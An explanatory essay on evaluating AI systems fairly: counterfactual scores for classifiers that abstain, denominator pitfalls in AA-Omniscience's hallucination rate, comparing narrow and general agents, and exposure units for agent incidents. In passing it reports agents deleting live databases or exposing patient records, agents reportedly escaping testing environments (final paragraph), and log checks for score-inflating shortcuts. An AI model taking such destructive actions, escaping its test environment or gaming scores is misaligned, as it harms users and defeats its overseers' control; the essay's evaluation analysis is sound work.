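People often can't agree on how to weigh refusals against errors. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats this as a hard problem in its own right and proposes a comparison that avoids it.

### Estimating the answers a model withheld

Choe and colleagues define a model's *counterfactual score* as the score it would have received if it had not been allowed to decline. In their example, two companies each offer image recognition in two versions, a free one that declines some images and a paid one that answers them all. A customer who has tried only the free versions wants to know which paid version is better.

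They treat each refusal as a missing answer and estimate it from the answers the model did give to similar questions. Suppose a test has 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones. The model answers 90% of the easy ones and gets 95% of those right. It answers 25% of the hard ones and gets 60% of those right. It therefore gives 640 answers, of which 573 are right, for an accuracy of 90%. Its estimated score on the whole test is

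0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81

This is the direct standardisation used earlier for crash rates, with the whole test as the common mix.

The estimate is valid under two conditions. The first, positivity, is that the model has some chance of answering every question. If the model in the example always declined hard questions, its accuracy on them could be anything from 0% to 100%, and its score on the whole test anything from 57% to 97%. The second condition is that, for a given question, the decision to decline is independent of whether the hidden answer was right. Choe and colleagues prove that the second condition holds if the test data are independent of the training data, because the model then has no access to the correct answers.

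Real questions don't come sorted into easy and hard, so Choe and colleagues fit two statistical models, one for the chance p(x) that the AI model answers question x and one for its expected score m(x) if it does. With s as the actual score on an answered question, they average the following over the whole test:

m(x) + (a ÷ p(x)) × (s − m(x))

When the model declines a question, a is 0 and only the prediction m(x) remains. When it answers, the second term corrects the prediction, by more for the kinds of question it seldom answers. Statisticians call this estimate *doubly robust* because an error in one fitted model has little effect if the other is accurate.

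In a simulation, two classifiers had selective accuracies of 86% and 81%, but would have scored 86% and 74% if they had answered everything. The 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference about 5% of the time, as they should, when the fitted models were flexible enough, but missed it every time when the fitted models were simple linear ones. The method can therefore fail badly, and in practice the tester would not notice.

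Choe and colleagues also tested their method on real images, where they could check the hidden answers. They gave one classifier two thresholds. The stricter version had a better selective score, and its coverage was 20 percentage points lower. The estimated difference in counterfactual scores was close to zero, which is correct for two copies of the same classifier. However, the thresholds were fixed, so this test violated the positivity condition. Success on one data set also doesn't guarantee success on others.

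The method is also harder to apply to chatbots because Choe and colleagues assume that the model has one hidden prediction for each question, whereas a chatbot's reasoning can vary each time it runs. The chatbot may decline mainly on runs where its reasoning has gone wrong, and an estimate based on the runs where it answers would then be too favourable. A tester can often avoid estimation by repeating the test with an instruction to answer every question, although that instruction may change the answers.

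A counterfactual score also rewards ability that the user may never see. It suits a customer who plans to buy the version that always answers, or a hospital that would fall back on the model's hidden prediction in an emergency. If no one will ever see the hidden answers, their quality doesn't matter, and the ideal model declines exactly the questions it would get wrong.

### The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience

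AA-Omniscience, a widely cited test of whether language models guess, shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs the test. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if they were confident. Another AI model graded each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

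If c, p, i and n are the numbers of responses with those four grades, the main results are

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + n)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + n)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + n)

The hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so its denominator shrinks as the model's knowledge grows, and each model's rate covers a different set of questions. Suppose model P knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions, guesses wrongly on half of the rest, and declines the others. Model Q knows 300, guesses wrongly on a quarter of the rest, and declines the others. P's hallucination rate is 50% and Q's is 25%, although P gives 150 wrong answers and Q gives 175.

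| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 150 | 175 |
| Declined | 150 | 525 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 25% |
| Selective risk | 18% | 37% |
| Net score | 55 | 12.5 |

Q's hallucination rate is half of P's, yet Q gives more wrong answers, and a user who receives an answer from Q is twice as likely to be misled. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't give the right answer. But the 300 questions P didn't get right are probably harder than most of Q's 700, so the two rates aren't a fair comparison even of caution. A tester could compare caution more fairly on the questions that neither model got right.

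Real results show the same pattern. When the test was new, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, which imply about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8, which imply a hallucination rate of about 49% but 31 wrong answers for every 36 right ones. Haiku guessed less often when it lacked the answer, but the answers Opus gave were more likely to be right.

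The hallucination rate can also make tiny models look good. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate of any model, at 1%. A model can get a rate that low without knowing much if it declines to answer nearly every question.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy and repaired ambiguous ones, but kept the same definition of the hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page now lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at maximum effort. Fable therefore answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is about 57%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which was second in accuracy, had a rate of 59% at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis,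 *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). About 13% of the answers Fable gave were wrong, although readers could easily take its hallucination rate to mean that more than half were.

Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate is only 4%. Artificial Analysis had already tested Argon by October, when Claude Opus 5.5 led with a net score of 48, so Argon's net score was at most 48. Together, these figures imply that Argon's accuracy was at most about 50%. At that accuracy, it would answer 50% of the questions correctly and 2% incorrectly, and decline most of the rest.

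Fable therefore gives far more right answers and Argon far fewer wrong ones. The net score settles this by treating one wrong answer as exactly cancelling one right answer, with no charge for refusing. Under that rule a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer instead costs k times what a right answer is worth, the scores are

Fable: 79 − 12k

Argon: 50 − 2k

The two are equal when k is 2.9. A user who would give up at least three right answers to avoid one wrong one should prefer Argon, if its accuracy really is 50%. If its accuracy is lower, k has to be higher for Argon to be the better choice.

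Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have a net score of 0, because refusals carry no penalty, and that score would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they first tested. The company's broader Intelligence Index gives accuracy on the test a 10% weight and "non-hallucination" a 5% weight. If non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that declined everything would get 5 points from these two measures, while a model that answered 20% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the rest would get 2.

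The published figures give only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve per effort setting, so they do not show how Fable would do if it declined as many questions as Argon. A tester could find out by asking Fable to state its confidence in each answer, then accepting only its most confident answers, up to the number Argon gives. Artificial Analysis also publishes a subset of the questions, and 86 models' net scores on it closely matched their scores on the private set. Anyone with access to both models could run them on that subset and count Fable's errors on the questions Argon answers.

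## Comparing narrow and general AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending an email or changing a file. A narrow agent does one kind of work, such as processing refunds, while a general agent does many kinds. The two attempt different tasks, may hand some back, and often get different amounts of help from people. But testers can usually give both agents the same task and repeat it as often as they like.

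### Describing each agent

The tester first needs a written description of what each agent is for and what it can do, because the word "agent" alone doesn't convey this. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI uses the word for systems that accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own process and use of tools.

A list of tools is more informative. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) divides tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something outside the agent. Some tools have a narrow purpose, such as transferring one cryptocurrency, while others have a general one, such as controlling a mouse. A refund agent that controls a web browser has a narrow job but could do much more than issue refunds.

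The description also needs to include the agent's permissions, because a user can set the same coding agent to ask for approval at every step or to carry out many steps from one prompt. The tester should record the model and its version, the documents it receives, and any limits on time and money.

Like cars, agents may be used in a much narrower domain than the one they are permitted to operate in. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Software work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. If downloads reflect use, a typical general agent's record comes mostly from software work and is weak evidence about its bookkeeping. Over the same period, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use, so older incident records come largely from agents that could change less.

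### Testing both agents on shared tasks

Suppose a shop is choosing between a refund agent and a general office agent. The shop gives both the same tasks and information, then counts how many tasks each completes correctly without help.

| Task type | Share of the shop's workload | Refund agent | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple refunds | 60% | 98% | 94% |
| Disputed refunds | 25% | 90% | 84% |
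| Emails to suppliers | 15% | not offered | 80% |

When the shop weights simple and disputed refunds by its own workload, as in the direct standardisation used earlier for crash rates, the refund agent completes 95.6% of refunds and the general agent 91.1%. Over the whole workload, the refund agent completes 81.3% of tasks and leaves the rest to staff, while the general agent completes 89.4%. The shop should look at both results, because the first shows which agent is better at refunds and the second shows how much work each would take off its staff.

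The number of test tasks also affects how confident the shop can be in the difference between the agents. If it tested both on 200 simple refunds, the refund agent failed on 4 and the general agent on 12. If they never failed on the same refund, the two-sided p-value is about 0.08, so the shop would need more tests to be confident.

As with models that decline questions, an agent usually does less harm by handing a task back than by getting it wrong, so the shop should count these outcomes separately. It should also record every time a person steps in, because counting only final successes would credit the agents with work their users did. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, more than half had needed at least one human intervention.

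Some outcomes will be unclear. OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes from its success charts, according to The Rundown AI. If an agent succeeds on 40 tasks and fails on 40, and nobody can judge the other 20, excluding them gives a success rate of 50%. The true rate could be from 40% to 60%, and the tester should publish that range.

### Operational design domains for general AI systems

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes extending the ODD from automated driving to AI systems in general. Her argument is that nobody can assess the safety of a general model for every conceivable task, because it has too many uses and each has its own risks. Aviation regulators don't attempt this for aircraft either. They certify a particular design against specific requirements, not a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment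 for each intended use of a general model, within an ODD that covers five categories:

- the application, such as law, health or marketing
- the people involved, including users, supervisors and anyone whose data the system uses
- the routes by which harm could arise, such as training data, sensors or the user interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language
- assets the organisation needs to protect, such as data, computing power and money

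For each hazard, the assessor multiplies its probability by its severity. Suppose an agent misreads one date in 1,000, whether it schedules staff meetings or chemotherapy. The error is more severe for chemotherapy, so an assessor could approve the agent for scheduling meetings but reject it for scheduling chemotherapy.

Khlaaf also distinguishes a safe system from one that does what its owner intended. A refund agent might meet its target for reducing fraud by rejecting honest claims from customers who write poor English. A test of whether the agent met its target would not reveal that harm, but assessors could find it if they considered language as a protected characteristic.

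The proposal is less precise than its counterpart in driving. Khlaaf names categories of conditions but gives no measured limits, such as millimetres of rain per hour, and she leaves estimating probabilities to future research. The boundary is also harder to enforce, because an office worker can ask a general agent for medical advice, whereas a robotaxi stays within its mapped area. A developer can enforce some limits by removing tools or training the model to refuse out-of-scope requests.

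One practical objection is that a general agent may have thousands of uses, so assessing each one would take too long. This is a serious problem for the developer, but less so for a hospital or shop that uses the agent for three or four jobs, because it can assess the agent on those jobs and block other uses.

### Scales of generality

Researchers have also tried to grade how general an agent is. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 416 desktop computer tasks and uses three grades. An S1 agent handles one scenario, such as managing a calendar. An S2 agent handles several scenarios in one domain, such as editing documents, sending emails and scheduling at work. An S3 agent does this across most or all of six domains, which include work, study, entertainment and system management.

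They combine these grades with five levels of automation, modelled on SAE's levels for driving. At L1 the agent carries out single clicks and keystrokes on request. At L2 it plans a simple task under predictable conditions, and at L3 it adapts when something unexpected happens. An L4 agent coordinates a complex job across several applications, and an L5 agent anticipates what the user needs. Using two scales avoids confusing an agent's range with its level of automation. For example, one agent could run a calendar at L4 and do nothing else, while another could work in all six domains but only at L2.

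An overall OS-MAP score still depends on the mix of tasks. About 62% of the tasks are at L1 or L2 and none are at L5, so the score mostly reflects simple work. OS-MAP bases its choice of tasks on surveys and usage statistics, partly adapted from mobile phone data. This makes the test more realistic than an arbitrary list of applications, but it won't match any particular company's workload.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* that researchers use "generalizable" for very different things. One team may mean that a robot can handle objects in several indoor settings, while another may mean that a web agent can both book travel and shop. They propose placing every agent on a shared tree of domains and tasks, built partly from a standard classification of industries. An agent's generality would then be the region of the tree where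 it performs consistently well, including on tasks unlike those its developers used for fine-tuning.

A region is more useful than a single grade for comparing agents because it shows where they overlap. Two agents graded S2 might have no tasks in common. But the size of a region depends on the success rate an agent must reach for a task to count as covered. An agent that completes 95% of bookings, 85% of purchases and 70% of refunds covers all three at a threshold of 70%, but only bookings at 90%. Developers should state the threshold along with the region.

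### How the setup decides the result

*AgentSLABench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) reports a large advantage for specialised agents in tests that limited time, memory and computing power. These are its success rates for the five main tasks.

| Task | Best general agent | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing out-of-stock products | 0% | 83.3% |
| Writing code for a given interface | 0% | 66.7% |
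| Web shopping | 0% | 100% |
| Travel planning | 0% | 83.3% |

The paper's abstract lists the travel agent's score as 100%, but its results table lists 83.3%. The "specialised" agent for factual questions was ReAct, which was also one of the general agents. Web shopping is therefore the only task on which a specialised agent scored 100% and every general agent scored 0%.

The specialised coding agent was built to look up the interface's documentation and fill in templates, and the specialised retail agent had built-in rules for substituting products. Madiraju and Madiraju do not list the tools, task information or underlying model that the general agents had. They partly attribute the general agents' failures to a lack of knowledge about the product catalogues, interfaces and travel constraints. A capable person without the catalogue would also fail, so the result may show only that having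 this information helps.

Zhang and colleagues classify ReAct as a framework for alternating between reasoning and acting rather than a finished agent. Its performance depends on the model and tools a developer adds to it.

Other results also suggest that something was wrong with the general agents' setup. They all scored 0% on debugging code, while the specialised travel planner scored 41.7%. It is hard to see why a travel planner would be better at debugging. The paper's introduction also describes a ReAct agent using GPT-4 that chose 78% of product substitutions correctly, against 83% for the specialised agent. It took 3.2 seconds and used 1.2 gigabytes of memory, well within the benchmark's limits of 180 seconds and 8 gigabytes. By those figures, the specialised agent's lead was 5 percentage points instead of 83.

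The sample was also very small. The protocol runs each agent three times per task, and the published 95% interval for the retail agent spans 0% to 100%. Even three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

A fairer experiment would test the general agent twice, once as sold and once with the same documents and tools as the specialised agent. The improvement between the two tests would show the value of the added documents and tools, and any remaining gap between the two agents would show the value of the specialised design. Using the same testing software for all agents also helps. Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which does this across nine benchmarks and checks agents' logs for shortcuts that inflate scores.

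Setup can matter just as much when both systems are general. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which models must work out how unfamiliar environments behave. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup. Astra is therefore 21 points ahead when the highest published scores are compared, but almost 9 points behind on the standard setup.

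The standard setup isn't necessarily neutral. OpenAI says that two settings improved the ARC-AGI-3 score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. One retained the model's reasoning between steps, and the other enabled compaction, which condenses earlier material to save space. A standard setup that discards reasoning may therefore disadvantage some models more than others. Astra's 100% is relevant to a customer who will use the adapted setup, but that customer also needs to know how Fable performs with a setup adapted to it.

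### How the mix of tasks decides the result

A single general agent can be excellent at one task and poor at another. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates that its agents succeeded without help on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. For a team that spends 80% of its tasks on monitoring and 20% on serving code, the expected success rate is

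0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 25% = 68%

For a team with the reverse workload, it is 36%. The first team could reasonably call the agent reliable enough for routine use, while the second would find that it usually fails. Both calculations assume that each team's tasks are about as difficult as OpenAI's.

Broad labels hide these differences. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the 25% figure under a headline about "core software engineering", a much wider category than serving code.

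A change in the mix of tasks can also make an agent appear to improve. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. But according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If a team moved from the second workload above to the first, its success rate would nearly double, from 36% to 68%, even if the agent stayed the same. OpenAI's agents probably improved, but the two percentages alone don't show by how much.

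### What the best-known measures sample

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises an agent's ability as a *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an agent is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

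The people who set the times knew little about each task beforehand, like new employees or freelancers. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do work that would take two hours for someone who knows the project well. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result.

An agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. In METR's data, the odds of success typically fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task length doubles. An agent with a two-hour horizon, meaning that it completes 50% of two-hour tasks, would then complete about 80% of 24-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. The horizon for users who need high reliability is therefore much shorter than the 50% horizon.

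The estimates can also depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's earlier set took between one and four hours, the range where the best models made most of their progress in 2025. METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates up to 27 hours for the best public models on tasks with checkable answers.

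When METR gave models the open-ended task of designing new tests of AI systems, however, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Time horizons made little sense in some domains because longer tasks weren't much harder. For example, models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short clips. METR's estimates are rough because it did not run most of these tests itself and the published scores came from different setups. They are still good evidence that a general agent's time horizon differs by domain, and that its software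 horizon does not apply to office work.

The Remote Labor Index samples a broader range of work, using real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do (Mazeika et al., *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). An agent succeeds if its result is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

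The index is better evidence than METR's software tasks of whether a client would accept the work. But freelance projects usually start with a written brief and end with a finished product, so the index is weaker evidence about jobs that depend on colleagues and knowledge of the organisation. A score of 41.3% doesn't conflict with a long time horizon, because the two measures sample different work and use different standards for success.

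### Average and consistent performance

Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of attempts. The first has a 90% chance of success on each task, while the second always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. If a tester runs every task five times, the first agent succeeds on all five attempts for only 59% of tasks, compared with 90% for the second. The second is easier to work with because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

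Real agents are a mixture of the two. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A tester who ran each task only once could not have separated these groups.

Google researchers tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer each question and its close variants correctly on every repeated try.

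The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. Faulty visual perception caused 73% of the errors, which matters more for an agent that reads screens than for one that receives text. The exam also tests answers, not long sequences of actions. But it shows that a near-perfect average can hide unreliable performance on easy questions, so testers should repeat and vary even simple tasks when comparing agents.

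### The case for each kind of agent

The best argument for a narrow agent is that its owner can test most of what it will do and remove the tools it doesn't need. Stein describes agents that deleted live databases or exposed patient records by mistake, and notes that they could do so because they had tools for irreversible actions. These incidents are strong evidence for limiting an agent's tools, but they don't show that narrow models are safer, because an owner could restrict a general model's tools in the same way.

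Cost is another advantage. In Madiraju and Madiraju's retail example, the specialised agent cost $0.002 per request and took 0.14 seconds, compared with $0.12 and 3.2 seconds for the general one. At a million requests a day, the daily cost would be $2,000 instead of $120,000. To include such differences in the comparison, they multiply success by a penalty for exceeding each budget:

adjusted success = success × min(1, time budget ÷ time used) × min(1, cost budget ÷ cost) × min(1, memory budget ÷ memory used)

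An agent that succeeds but takes twice the permitted time scores 0.5. The formula makes the trade-off between success and speed explicit, but 0.5 may be too high if the customer has already left and too low if nobody is waiting.

The case for a general agent is that a lot of work doesn't fit into predefined categories. A disputed refund may require reading a courier's website, writing to a supplier and correcting the accounts. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index in about a year is good evidence that general agents are becoming useful for varied work. It is also a reason not to rely on old comparisons, because a narrow agent that was clearly better last year may not be now. But Fable fell short of the human standard on nearly three-fifths of the projects, and OpenAI's figures of 79% and 25% show how uneven a general agent can be even within AI research.

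None of this evidence settles whether specialisation itself makes an agent better. That would take a test that gave narrow and general agents the same information, tools and budget.

The shop could also use both agents, sending refunds to the refund agent and supplier emails to the general one. This would complete 93.3% of the workload, compared with 89.4% for the general agent alone. However, the shop would need a way to sort the tasks. If every wrongly sorted task fails, about 96% of tasks must be sorted correctly to match the general agent alone.

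### Exposure units for agent incidents

An agent's incident rate depends on the unit of exposure. Suppose the refund agent and the general agent each cause 10 incidents of similar severity, the refund agent over 100,000 short tasks and the general agent over 2,000 long ones.

| Exposure | Refund agent | General agent | Refund agent's incident rate | General agent's incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
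| Tasks | 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 per 1,000 | 5 per 1,000 |
| Actions | 500,000 | 500,000 | 20 per million | 20 per million |
| Hours the agent ran | 1,667 | 1,000 | 6 per 1,000 | 10 per 1,000 |
| Hours a person would have needed | 5,000 | 8,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 1.25 per 1,000 |

The general agent is 50 times as dangerous as the narrow agent per task, equally dangerous per action, and 38% less dangerous per hour of human work replaced. Tasks are a natural unit when the agents do the same job, but here a task is three minutes of human work for the narrow agent and four hours for the general one. A company that wants to hand over a fixed amount of work should use the per-hour figure in the last row, which accounts for this difference.

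Incidents per hour of running time is a poor measure of safety because it depends on the agent's speed. If a faster chip halves the time an agent takes to do the same work and nothing else changes, the agent's hourly incident rate doubles. The hourly rate is more useful for deciding how many people need to be on duty to respond to incidents.

Counting actions comes closest to counting opportunities for harm, but most actions may be harmless. If the refund agent changed something in 100,000 of its actions and the general agent in 50,000, their rates would be 100 and 200 per million changes. Testers also have to agree on what counts as one action, since one agent may edit ten files with a single command while another uses ten commands. Counting only irreversible changes would be even better for judging the risk of serious harm.

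Longer records also provide less certainty than they seem to if many agents use the same model. By the rule of three, 3,000 tasks without an incident would put the upper bound on the incident rate at about 1 per 1,000 tasks. That assumes incidents are independent, but Stein warns that a fault in one model can affect every agent built on it. A thousand copies of an agent could run for months without an incident and then all fail after the same update.

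Public counts of agent incidents, like the federal crash reports, often have no denominator. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the state's attorney general says OpenAI's agents escaped testing environments. Nobody can use that count to compare OpenAI's agents with another company's without knowing how many tests there were and what permissions the agents had.
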